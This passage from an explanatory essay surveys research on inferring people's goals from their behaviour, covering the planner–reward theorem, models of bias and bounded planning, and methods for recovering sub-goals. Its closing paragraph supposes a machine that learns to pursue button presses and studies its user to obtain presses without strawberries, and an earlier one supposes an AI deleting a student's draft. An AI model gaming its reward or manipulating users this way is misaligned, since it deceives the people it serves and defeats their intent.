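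This shows that the odd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. To show that a preference for simplicity would lead us to choose them, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the sensible pair to be much longer. They conjecture that it is, for three reasons. A sensible pair has to include the exact size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, between people and within one person. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

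These reasons are weaker than the theorem. They show that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture is about which takes longer to describe. If a brain produces its behaviour by planning for goals, the sensible pair might be the shortest program for that behaviour, and the odd pairs would then be slightly longer. Even a small difference in length can matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. A physicist could construct a rival similar to the odd pairs, a "law of nature" that just lists everything that ever happens, but few would take this to show that simplicity is useless in physics.

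Even so, relying on simplicity here would be rash. Nobody knows whether a brain has a separate part corresponding to R, and the shortest program for somebody's behaviour may divide it in a way unrelated to what they want. The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. In a language where "minimise" is as short as "maximise", wanting the drill and wanting to avoid it can be equally simple, and an observer's choice between them should not depend on the details of a programming language.

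### What can break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's motives, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs, which they call *normative assumptions*, go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They see the theorem as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

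The observer can start by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the reversed pair, since a person who wanted to be without a drill would be unlikely to keep fetching one. But it doesn't rule out a reward for each step or a reward of zero, because the person's behaviour is optimal for both. The observer therefore also needs an assumption about rewards, for example that people care more about results, such as a shelf on the wall, than about which way they step.

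Another approach uses cases where the observer already knows the goal. If the person has announced that they are getting the drill, their wrong turns show how they search and forget, and the observer can apply this to occasions when they announce nothing. Filan mentioned a trick from economics for producing such cases. If an experimenter pays people in lottery tickets, theory implies that two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one, which is not true of money. (It stops working, he noted, once somebody owns all the tickets.)

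The accuracy of labels of this kind depends on the method that produced them. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) say in *Human irrationality* that they studied simulated people partly for this reason. An experimenter who misjudged which biases affected people's choices or reports would get the labels wrong and then mistake agreement with them for success.

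Both remedies add information that behaviour lacks, so neither refutes the theorem. They work better for some goals than for others. Most people looking for a key can reliably say so, and an onlooker can check by handing them one. We can also safely assume that they are fairly good at finding keys. Both the labels and the assumption are much less reliable when the goal is what someone wants from the next thirty years.

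### One missing bias

An observer who ignores a person's failings in effect assumes there are none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites a warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that a wrong assumption about these failings can make the results arbitrarily bad. Procrastination is a case simple enough to calculate.

Suppose a visitor is coming and the person has nine days left to put up the shelf, which takes 1 unit of effort. The observer thinks the person is equally likely to want the shelf or to hardly care about it. If they want it, it is worth 3 to them, minus 0.1 for each day of delay. If they hardly care, it is worth 0.5 whenever it goes up. Someone who wants the shelf should put it up on the first day, but this person puts it up on the ninth.

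One observer assumes that people are noisily rational, with β at 4. Someone who hardly cares about the shelf would wait each day with probability 0.88, since the work isn't worth the effort to them. Someone who wants the shelf would wait with probability 0.40, since a day's delay matters little to them. Each day of waiting therefore multiplies the odds that the person hardly cares by about 2.2. After eight days of waiting, the work on the ninth is too little evidence to reverse the observer's conclusion that the person hardly cares.

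Another observer thinks it just as likely that the person is a procrastinator, who gives everything after today half its proper weight. Effort tomorrow feels half as large as effort now, so a procrastinator keeps deciding to do the job tomorrow. Even if they want the shelf, they wait on each of the first eight days with probability 0.86. On the last day they can no longer put the job off, and they do it with probability 0.60. The observers estimate the probability that the person wants the shelf as follows.

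| | At the start | After six days of waiting | After the shelf goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer who allows only for noise | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Observer who allows for procrastination | 50% | 25% | 70% |

The first observer ends up almost certain that the person doesn't want the shelf they just put up. More data of the same kind would make this worse, because the person makes the same mistake every day, whereas noise would cancel out over time. Shah made a similar point to Filan. A noisily rational model treats mistakes as random, so when the same mistake keeps happening, like a coin that keeps coming up tails, the observer more naturally concludes that the person wanted the bad result.

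Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasure may infer that they enjoy writing through the night, and so mistake a means for an end. Shah and colleagues add that nobody would want an AI system to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

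Chan and colleagues measured how much less accurate inference becomes when a program misjudges how an agent is irrational. They created different kinds of irrational agent by changing one part at a time of the standard equation for calculating the value of a situation. Changing the probabilities produced optimists and agents with an illusion of control, and changing the weight on later rewards produced short-sighted agents. A program then inferred each agent's reward function from its behaviour. When the program treated a systematically biased agent as noisily rational, the result could be worse than keeping the prior. A program that assumed the right type of bias, without its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed noise.

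More surprisingly, they also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about an agent's rewards than perfectly rational behaviour does, given a correct model and enough data. In tests on 20 small random environments, this was true of seven of the eight kinds of irrationality in at least one setting. For example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays put. A person's failings can therefore be evidence of what they want, as they were for the procrastinator on the ninth day. The result is less encouraging in practice than in theory, because the program knew the exact form of each bias, and real people have several at once.

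### An agent that plans part of the way

Some mistakes come from the effort of planning itself. Somebody may set out for the workshop, reach the door and only then realise that they need a key. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this kind of mistake into the planner. Their agent

1. draws a random budget, which limits how many situations it will consider;
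2. searches ahead from where it is, favouring situations that look cheap to reach and close to the goal, but with some randomness;
3. stops when the budget runs out and adopts a plan to a promising situation it has found;
4. carries out that plan, and starts again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The randomness affects what the agent thinks of, whereas a noisily rational agent plans perfectly and then makes mistakes when it acts. The partial plans also contain the sub-goals, since the agent may, for example, have planned only as far as getting to the door.

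An observer can invert this model with *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS). The program keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with the partial plan the agent may be following. After every observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit and can replace those that don't. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every goal in advance.

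Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains. In one, a taxi has to take a passenger to the right place. In another, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In a third, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In the fourth, which has about 10³⁰ possible situations, an intruder carries out one of 20 possible sets of attacks on computer servers.

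They compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which needs the value of every situation for every goal. The larger domains have far too many situations for that, so one version sampled them at random. Another was given all the recordings beforehand, an unrealistic advantage, and concentrated on the situations that occurred in them. The table shows how often each program ranked the true goal first three-quarters of the way through a recording.

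| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did best in the tiny taxi domain, but it did no better than guessing in the gem and intrusion domains. SIPS was also far faster in those two domains, taking under a second per step in the gem maze, compared with about two and a half minutes for Bayesian IRL. The comparison doesn't show that SIPS models human planning correctly. Most of its advantage came from avoiding a calculation that Bayesian IRL couldn't finish, and the version of Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge usually ranked the true goal first slightly more often than SIPS at this stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had also generated the imperfect recordings with the same agent model that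 SIPS uses to interpret them.

A better test used recordings of five people. SIPS identified their goal 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the block task. In the maze, its accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when agents gave up planning sooner than the program assumed. In a small pilot study, eight people watched ten recordings from the maze, six of them showing detours or failures. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge. When an agent turned back for a key it had overlooked, the IRL program kept favouring the gem the agent had first seemed to want, because it models agents as noisy, and a noisy agent quite often undoes its own steps.

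*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of error. The agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants, or it may carry out an action it didn't intend, such as dropping a block. The sequence of actions often suggests which error occurred. Turning back for forgotten keys one step out of the house looks like a slip, while turning back only at the bus stop looks more like a failure to plan.

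The researchers showed recordings from the maze and the block task to 52 people. In one recording, an agent that needed more keys to reach the red gem wasted a key on the first door. As soon as it opened the door, people recognised that it wanted the red gem, even though the gem was now out of reach. The noisily rational model instead lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, which was still in reach. In another recording, the agent spelled "paer". People took this as an attempt at "pear", while the noisily rational model gave a higher probability to "reap", which needed fewer further moves.

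The full model matched people's judgements best overall in both tasks, though simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. In the block task, even the noisily rational model handled short-sighted plans well, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. Treating mistakes as random noise may therefore be good enough when they are brief, but it fails when they last long enough to look deliberate.

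These programs still choose from a short list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't model how goals serve further goals. Their observer could infer from a bungled attempt to get the key that somebody wants the drill, but couldn't infer what the drill is for.

### Learning the failings from examples

With SIPS, a programmer had to decide what sort of mistakes agents make. Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn this from data. Their network takes the layout of an environment and a reward function and produces a policy, so training it to match a person's behaviour also teaches it that person's biases. An observer can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches the observed behaviour.

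Because of the planner–reward theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and that rewards depend on the situation and not on the action. The second assumption excludes a person who wants each step for its own sake. They then compared two methods, each with a further assumption. In one, the observer is given the rewards for some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards for the rest. In the other, the observer is given no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They implemented this by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusting the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

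The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six agents: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident and two that overvalued the near future. One of those last two foresaw its own temptation and took a detour to avoid it. Each agent also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by computing the optimal plan for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

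| How the observer obtained its planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started near optimal and learned with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Learned with the rewards from an arbitrary start | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates the theorem. The method that did not assume a competent demonstrator inferred almost useless rewards, but it was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do next. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids with the walls moved, compared with 63.6% for the method that started near optimal. This directly supports Christiano's argument, since an engineer who chose between the methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred almost useless goals.

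The two methods with extra assumptions did better than assuming an optimal or noisy demonstrator, and known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. For the optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the share of reward from about 87% to 98%, and they judged that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results support learning somewhat more than that, because the exact planner had an advantage only when it roughly fitted the demonstrator. It earned less than 10% of the reward with two of the noisy demonstrators and 71.9% on average, well below either learned planner.

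The more serious limits are in the assumptions. Shah told Filan that he couldn't say formally what it means to plan "in the same way" in different environments, because a planner could contain a separate rule for each one. In practice, he relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. Shah and colleagues also note that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Someone who always underestimates how long it takes to put up a shelf may be realistic about cooking times. All the demonstrators were simulated, with 8,000 demonstrations for each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a household where the observer has seen someone put up two shelves.

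### When no goal is being pursued

Behaviour can look goal-directed without a goal behind it, a possibility that the observers described so far do not allow for. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. An onlooker would naturally say that it wants to rid the world of blue objects. But if somebody fits a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the robot fires at yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. An agent that wanted less blue in the world, and knew about the lens, would take it off. The robot only follows a rule that connects an image to a shot, and has no representation of a world with less blue in it or plan for bringing one about.

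An observer could revise the goal, perhaps to "shoot at whatever looks blue to the camera". The revised goal fits everything the robot does, but only in the way that a reward for each step fits everything a person does, and it adds nothing to the robot's rule. The robot is correctly described as the planner that follows π and ignores the reward, a description that seemed an empty mathematical possibility for a person in the hall.

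People may do some things automatically, without pursuing a goal. Psychologists distinguish *goal-directed* actions, which depend on what a person expects an action to achieve and how much they want that result now, from *habits*, which a familiar situation triggers directly. Researchers tell the two apart using *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the result of an action less attractive and see whether the action becomes less frequent.

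In a classic version, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then fed the rats those pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards, so the rats came to avoid the pellets. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing. If pressing had still produced pellets, even rats pressing from habit would eventually have stopped, because they could have learned afresh that pressing led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rats could press less only by combining what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. They did press less, which is evidence that they had been pressing to get the pellets.

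Adams (1982) found that practice affected whether rats kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. Rats that had pressed it 100 times beforehand pressed less, but rats that had pressed it 500 times carried on much as before. An observer would not have seen this difference in an ordinary training session.

In the hall, a comparable test would be for the person to decide against the shelf, and so have no use for the drill. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the Saturday walk to the drawer is a habit. After the decision, a person with the habit would still make the walk with probability 0.9, while a person who acts only to get the drill would make it with probability 0.1. If the person goes to the drawer, the probability of a habit rises to 0.69. This calculation also needs a normative assumption, that people who act for a result tend to stop once they no longer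 want it. The planner–reward theorem covers behaviour after devaluation as well as before, so a sufficiently strange planner could fit both.

A habit can still reveal something about a person's goals. Someone who goes to the drawer without thinking probably began doing so because they wanted the key. The observer may therefore be right about the walk's original purpose and wrong only about what the person wants now. A machine designed to help should offer the key to someone who is looking for the drill, but it might do better to remind someone acting from habit that the job is off.

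We know less about how often people act from habit in this strict sense than the work with rats might suggest. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had trained for three days did not. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people's responses habitual. Repetition alone is therefore poor evidence that somebody has stopped acting for a reason. An observer who sees the same walk every Saturday still has to find out whether the walks continue once the reason for them is gone.

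## How have programs recovered sub-goals from demonstrations?

A recording of someone's behaviour doesn't mark where they stopped pursuing one sub-goal and began the next. A program that recovers sub-goals has to find these breaks and work out what each segment was for. A recording of T actions has T−1 places where a break might fall, so there are 2^(T−1) ways to divide it into consecutive segments. For 20 actions, that is 524,288 ways.

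The program must also assign a sub-goal to each segment. In a test world of 20 × 20 squares, nine of them walls, a person might be heading for any of 391 squares. If each of the 20 actions could be aimed at any of these squares, there are 391^20, or about 7 × 10^51, possible explanations. Scoring even one of them requires planning, because the program must compute good routes to the drawer to evaluate whether a step is a sensible way to get there.

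Planning once for each square gives the best route to it from every other square, so 391 runs of the planner are enough for every segment. If the score for a recording is the sum of the scores for its segments, *dynamic programming* can find the best way to divide the recording by building on the best ways to divide its shorter beginnings. Twenty actions contain only 210 stretches of consecutive actions, so the program has to score 210 × 391, or 82,110, combinations of stretch and sub-goal.

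These savings don't shorten the list of possible sub-goals, which is easy to write for a grid but not for a household. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a room, such as whether the drawer is open and whether the person has the key. For a given sub-goal, each fact must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sub-goals. Researchers have relied on designers, demonstrators and, more recently, AI models to narrow the list. Scores from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but newer programs still use some of the same methods to reduce the search.

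### Comparing plans that do and don't fit

In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner avoided dividing the recording at all. They started with a list of possible final goals and used an ordinary planning program to find, for each goal, the cheapest plan that included the observed actions. If this plan cost no more than the cheapest plan overall, the goal remained a candidate. In 2010 they published a version that allows for imperfect planning. For each goal, it calculates

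Δ = (cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations) − (cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't),

and takes the probability of the observations, given that goal, to be 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

In the house with the locked workshop, suppose an observer sees the person only once, at the drawer, and that borrowing a drill from a neighbour counts as 12 steps. The shortest plan for getting a drill by way of the drawer takes 8 steps, and the shortest that avoids the drawer counts as 12, so Δ is −4. For tea, the shortest plan takes 10 steps by way of the drawer and 4 without it, so Δ is 6. With β at 1, the probability of seeing the person at the drawer is 0.98 if they want the drill and 0.002 if they want tea.

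The method needs only two runs of the planner for each goal, however many ways there are to divide the recording. It also works when the recording has gaps, because the planner fills in whatever the observer missed. The sub-goals come from the plan, as in inverse planning.

The designers have to list the final goals and describe each action, including what it requires and what it changes. If they leave out the lock, the program will misread the trip to the drawer, just as an observer who didn't know about the lock would. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which allows for partial and mistaken plans, needs the same information.

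### A local goal for each stretch

Bernard Michini and Jonathan How (2012) assigned each action in a recording to a sub-goal, with no limit on the number of sub-goals. To keep the number small, their program favours sub-goals that it is already using. A sub-goal that explains n other actions has a prior weight of n, while a new one has a small fixed weight. However, the prior ignores the order of the actions, so a single stray step in the middle of a long walk can easily get its own sub-goal.

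Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, added the order. In their model, each action has a link to another action or to itself, and links between actions close together in time are more probable. All the actions that a chain of links connects share one sub-goal. The program repeatedly removes one link and draws a new one. If the new link would join groups A and B, its weight is

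(closeness in time) × L(A and B together) / (L(A) × L(B)),

where L is the probability of a group's actions, averaged over all the candidate sub-goals.

This ratio discourages unnecessary sub-goals. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and only one of them gives the actions in A more than a negligible probability, 0.5. The same is true of B, with the same candidate. L is then 0.005 for each group and 0.0025 for the two together, so the ratio is 100, and the program will almost certainly merge them. If the actions in B were probable only under a different candidate, the ratio would be close to zero.

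The model can also let stretches far apart in time share a sub-goal. The score is then no longer a simple sum over segments, so the program samples likely groupings. A second version links places instead of moments, which suits a person whose aims don't change during the recording. It can also predict what the person would do in places they never visited. In a world of 400 squares, the links can form 400^400 arrangements, about 10^1041, which is too many to check.

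Šošić and colleagues recorded eight sets of movements by guiding a robot arm by hand, then divided the recordings themselves to provide the right answers. On average, their program located the sub-goals with over 70% less error than the 2012 method. In most of the recordings, the typical error was about the width of one square, or 1 cm. This is good evidence that the order of actions helps, but the researchers' divisions were somewhat subjective near the transitions between movements. The researchers also let the programs consider only squares that the arm had visited.

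The designers have to supply a map and the effects of each action, but they don't have to list the sub-goals or say how many there are. The program has to plan for every candidate sub-goal in advance. It recovers only a location, often a rough one, with no meaning attached. In one test, a path led around the end of a wall, and a large area behind the wall remained plausible because a person heading anywhere in that area would have taken the same path.

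### Sub-goals from the demonstrator

A demonstrator can narrow the search by describing the task. In *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) paired each recording with a description such as "collect-wood then craft-boat then go-across-river". The program has to learn what these terms mean and when in the recording each sub-goal was reached. But the description specifies three sub-goals in order, which reduces the number of ways to divide a recording of 20 actions from 524,288 to 171.

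For each term, the program learns a *classifier*, a neural network that estimates whether a situation counts as having reached the sub-goal. Starting with poor classifiers, it

1. searches for cheap ways to complete the described task from each point in the recording;
2. scores each recorded action by how probable it would be for a noisily rational person doing that task;
3. uses dynamic programming to place the breaks where the actions make most sense, and where the finished sub-goal holds but the next one doesn't yet;
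4. adjusts the classifiers to improve the score, especially compared with the scores for descriptions of other tasks.

The program repeats these steps over all the recordings. In effect, it forms a concept for each term by looking for the one that would make the demonstrator's actions rational. The actions for different sub-goals may overlap. Someone who is going to mine gold and then build a boat may collect the wood for the boat on the way to the mine. The description still fits because it gives only the order in which the person completes the sub-goals.

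Luo and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where an agent mines materials and makes things, and in a simulated playroom where a robot moves between six objects. They used 400 demonstrations of each task. The table shows how often each method completed a task in a new setting, both for tasks it had trained on and for new combinations of familiar terms.

| Method | Crafting, trained tasks | Crafting, new tasks | Playroom, trained tasks | Playroom, new tasks |
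|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational sub-goals | 99.6% | 97.8% | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| IRL | 36.5% | 1.8% | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 11.2% | 0.8% | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| Imitation with the order of sub-goals built in | 5.2% | 0.3% | 38.2% | 31.5% |

The large lead on new tasks suggests that the classifiers can be reused, since the planner could combine them in new ways. But the comparison favours this method, because the IRL program had to interpret the description as raw text and the imitation programs had no model of the world to plan with. The results also measure task completion, which is only an indirect test of whether the classifiers captured the meanings of the terms.

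A person can also help by pointing out the sub-goals directly. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a person first gives a few full demonstrations, perhaps only one or two, and marks the critical states. To teach a car to park, for example, they might mark the place where it has to turn. The program then tries each part of the task separately, and the person demonstrates again only the parts where it fails. The program also learns from its failures, which are evidence of what the person doesn't want.

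Pan and colleagues report that in several path-planning tasks their method needed a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary IRL did. The method is useful for teaching a machine, but it doesn't solve the problem of inferring sub-goals, because the person has already supplied them. It also helps little when an observer has only a recording of someone who wasn't trying to teach.

### Explanations written as programs

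*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) presents a more recent system that needs neither a description nor marked sub-goals. The system is meant to infer a task from one to three demonstrations and carry it out with different objects in a different layout. It writes each possible explanation as a short Python program that takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns instructions for a robot planner. These instructions can require certain facts to become true, put several requirements in order, or impose a constraint throughout.

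For example, a person puts kitchen utensils into a pot, upright and in order of size. The explanation can select whatever utensils are in the scene, sort them by size and require each in turn to be upright in the pot. In a scene with a spatula and a brush, this becomes an instruction to put in the spatula and then the brush. The explanation leaves out most of the person's tactics, such as how they held the spatula, so the planner can choose tactics that suit the new scene.

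A *vision-language model*, an AI model that works with both images and text, proposes the explanations. The planner then tests each one. It first chooses a sequence of operations, such as picking up a mug and placing it on a coaster, and then looks for grasps, positions and movements that avoid collisions. The score for an explanation depends on

- whether the demonstration did what the explanation requires, since the system rules out any explanation that it contradicts;
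- whether the person's strategy was sensible compared with other ways of doing the same thing;
- how much the explanation narrows down what the person would have done.

To compare strategies, the system samples many ways of carrying out each one and calculates

F = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × cost)),

where a failed attempt adds zero to the average. A lower F is better. Suppose β is 1 and the system tries each strategy ten times. Every attempt at the first strategy costs 3, so its F is 3. The second strategy works only once, at a cost of 2, so its F is about 4.3. The system expects a person to choose the first, even though the single best movement belongs to the second, because people tend to prefer methods that they can rely on.

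The last part of the score matters because vague explanations fit almost anything. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. The explanation "put the mug down" fits this, but perhaps only one in five ways of putting the mug down would leave it on the coaster, and only one in fifty of those would keep it upright throughout. If all these movements take the same effort, the explanation that includes both requirements makes the demonstration 250 times as probable as the vaguer one does. But with a single demonstration, an accident can look like a requirement. The mug's handle may happen to point towards the window, which would also be improbable unless the person had intended it. Further demonstrations help because the same accident is unlikely to happen every time.

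After scoring the explanations, the system returns the results, including which requirements failed, to the vision-language model, which proposes improved versions. The main experiments used three rounds of this. The model therefore narrows endless possible programs to a few plausible ones for the planner to test.

Zandonati and colleagues first used 35 tasks in which an agent moves coloured shapes around a flat surface. In 25 of them, the main difficulty was working out which shapes should go where. The other ten had more complicated rules, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't. The baseline used the same vision-language model and information about the scene, but improved its explanations without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the best explanation led to the right result in a new scene.

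| Tasks and demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| More complicated rules, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

The planner's scores made a large difference in the spatial tasks with three demonstrations. Without the scores, the extra demonstrations hardly helped. The evidence is much weaker for the complicated rules, because the difference between 24% and 14% is less than twice its standard error.

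The researchers also showed the demonstrations to 24 people and excluded one who had misunderstood the survey. Participants described each task after one video and again after two more. They made many mistakes, but with the same number of demonstrations they identified the task more often than the system did with its first choice. The system did better with three demonstrations than people did with one. It matched people when the researchers counted any of its top five explanations and beat them with any of its top ten, but this comparison favours the system because each person gave only one answer.

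In tests with a real robot arm, the system had to infer four long sorting and tidying tasks. It identified three of the four correctly, whether it had one demonstration or three. Its plans succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. The version without the planner's scores succeeded in 10% after three demonstrations. Zandonati and colleagues attribute the alternatives' occasional successes to coincidence, because no alternative identified any of the tasks correctly. Four tasks are too few to show how often the system would succeed in an ordinary home, and the percentages leave out physical mishaps, such as dropped objects.

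A more basic limit is that the system can't infer a goal that the person never achieved. If someone holds a mug over the coaster and then puts it somewhere else, the system assigns zero probability to the explanation that they wanted it on the coaster. Zandonati and colleagues accepted this limit because it makes testing explanations much faster. The system can handle a mistake that the person later corrects, but it would fail in Meltzoff's study, where the infants inferred the goal of an adult who never managed to pull the toy apart.

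### Found or chosen from a list?

These programs differ in how much of the answer their designers or users supplied.

| Method | Supplied in advance | Worked out from the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plan recognition as planning | Possible final goals, and the facts and actions that plans can use | Which final goal fits, and the sub-goals in a plan for it |
| Šošić and colleagues | A map and the effects of actions | How many sub-goals there are, where they are and when each applies |
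| Luo and colleagues | The name and order of each sub-goal, and a model of the world | What each name means and when the person reached each sub-goal |
| Pan and colleagues | The sub-goals themselves | A reward function for the task |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Basic relations and operations, and a trained model that suggests explanations | Which combination of objects, relations, order and constraints fits |

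The program for the robot arm comes closest to finding sub-goals without being told what to look for. It can do so because every sub-goal is a single state on a map, but this also limits what it can find. In the house, it might find that the person was heading for the drawer and, if the map also recorded who had the key, that they went there to get the key. It couldn't discover the key if the map left it out. It would also treat having the key in the hall and having it in the kitchen as different sub-goals.

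*Rational Inverse Reasoning* can build sub-goals that nobody listed, such as putting the one object of a different colour in the top right-hand corner, but it builds them from a fixed set of basic relations. On the real robot, these were that an object is in, on or held by something, with further conditions on its position and how the robot grips it. The planner could only pick objects up, move them and put them down. Wiping a table changes none of those relations. The system might record that someone picked up a cloth and put it back, but it could not express the sub-goal of a clean table.

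The vision-language model presumably also has a lot of knowledge about what people tend to do with mugs and pots. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, as the results without the planner show. But the planner can only support or reject the model's suggestions, so if the model never suggests the right explanation, the system can't choose it.

### On the path or aimed for?

A program may also find a state that the person passed through without caring about it. Suppose anyone carrying the key from the drawer to the workshop has to pass the front door. Every successful recording then contains both the door and the key, so a program that looked only for what the recordings have in common would have no basis for choosing the key over the door.

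Some older methods look for *bottlenecks*, states such as doorways that connect one part of an environment to another. Luo and colleagues cite Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002) and Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), who find bottlenecks from the pattern of possible moves. A bottleneck can be a useful waypoint for a robot learning its way around a building, but it depends on the building, so these methods identify the same doorway whether a person is going for tea or for a drill. Pan and colleagues' definition has a similar weakness, since it counts as a sub-goal any critical state that the agent must visit to complete the task.

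Even a program that models planning can favour such states by mistake. Šošić and colleagues traced the problem to the usual formula for a noisily rational person, which depends on total reward. If the supposed sub-goal is a place that people often pass through or find hard to leave, the modelled person collects its reward repeatedly. The larger totals make the person seem more certain about how to get there.

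For example, suppose stepping forward is worth 5 and stepping back 4 if the aim is an open square, while the same steps are worth 50 and 40 if the aim is a corner. With β at 1, the person steps forward with probability 0.73 when heading for the open square and almost 1 when heading for the corner. If the program starts with the two aims equally likely, then after ten steps forward it calculates that the corner is about 23 times as likely as the open square, although a person heading for either should have taken the same steps.

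To correct this, Šošić and colleagues rescale the values in each situation so that the best action has a value of 1 and the worst 0. The two explanations then fit equally well. The correction reduces the false preference for corners and passageways, but it doesn't show where the person was going. In one example, an agent walks towards a set of corridors, and every square in those corridors remains a plausible goal.

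Under Zandonati and colleagues' stricter rule, a rational agent's detour is evidence of a sub-goal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. Passing the front door is therefore not evidence of a sub-goal, because the direct route goes that way. In the locked house, fetching the key is also not evidence that the person wants the key for its own sake. The program can identify the key as a means only if its planner has a model of what the key opens.

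Without that knowledge, a program might infer which sub-goals depend on which from the order of events. Luo and colleagues do this by counting how often the person reached one sub-goal before another. In tasks with four or five sub-goals, a search guided by these counts reached a 70% success rate after examining 4,311 situations, while a search without sub-goals needed 19,220. The counts are useful for planning, but they can mislead an observer who wants to explain the person's behaviour. For example, someone may always hang up their coat before fetching the drill, even though fetching the drill doesn't depend on it.

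Changing the layout can show whether a person needs something or only passes it on the way, just as it can help to separate means from ends. A person who needs a key will go to the kitchen if somebody moves it there, but a person who only used to pass the coat hooks will stop passing them if somebody moves them to the bedroom.

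## Does learning to predict people teach a machine their goals?

Most of the programs that recovered sub-goals from demonstrations had a planner and a description of what each action does, which imitation learners and language models usually lack at the start. Engineers train these models to predict what people will do or write next, in the hope that good predictions require some grasp of what people are trying to achieve. Christiano pointed out that even a perfect predictor reproduces a person's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. Real predictors may also predict the recorded actions well without having learned the person's goal, because they have learned something that happened to accompany it.

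Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how researchers could tell the difference. Their exchange began with Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), which lists the difficulties of getting a very capable machine to paint all the cars on Earth pink without doing anything terrible. In one example, a user holds strawberries and other objects up to a camera while another user presses a button for each real strawberry. The machine could learn to look for strawberries, or for whatever makes the second user press the button. Both fit all the data, but a machine that pursued button presses might study the user and find ways to get presses without any strawberries.

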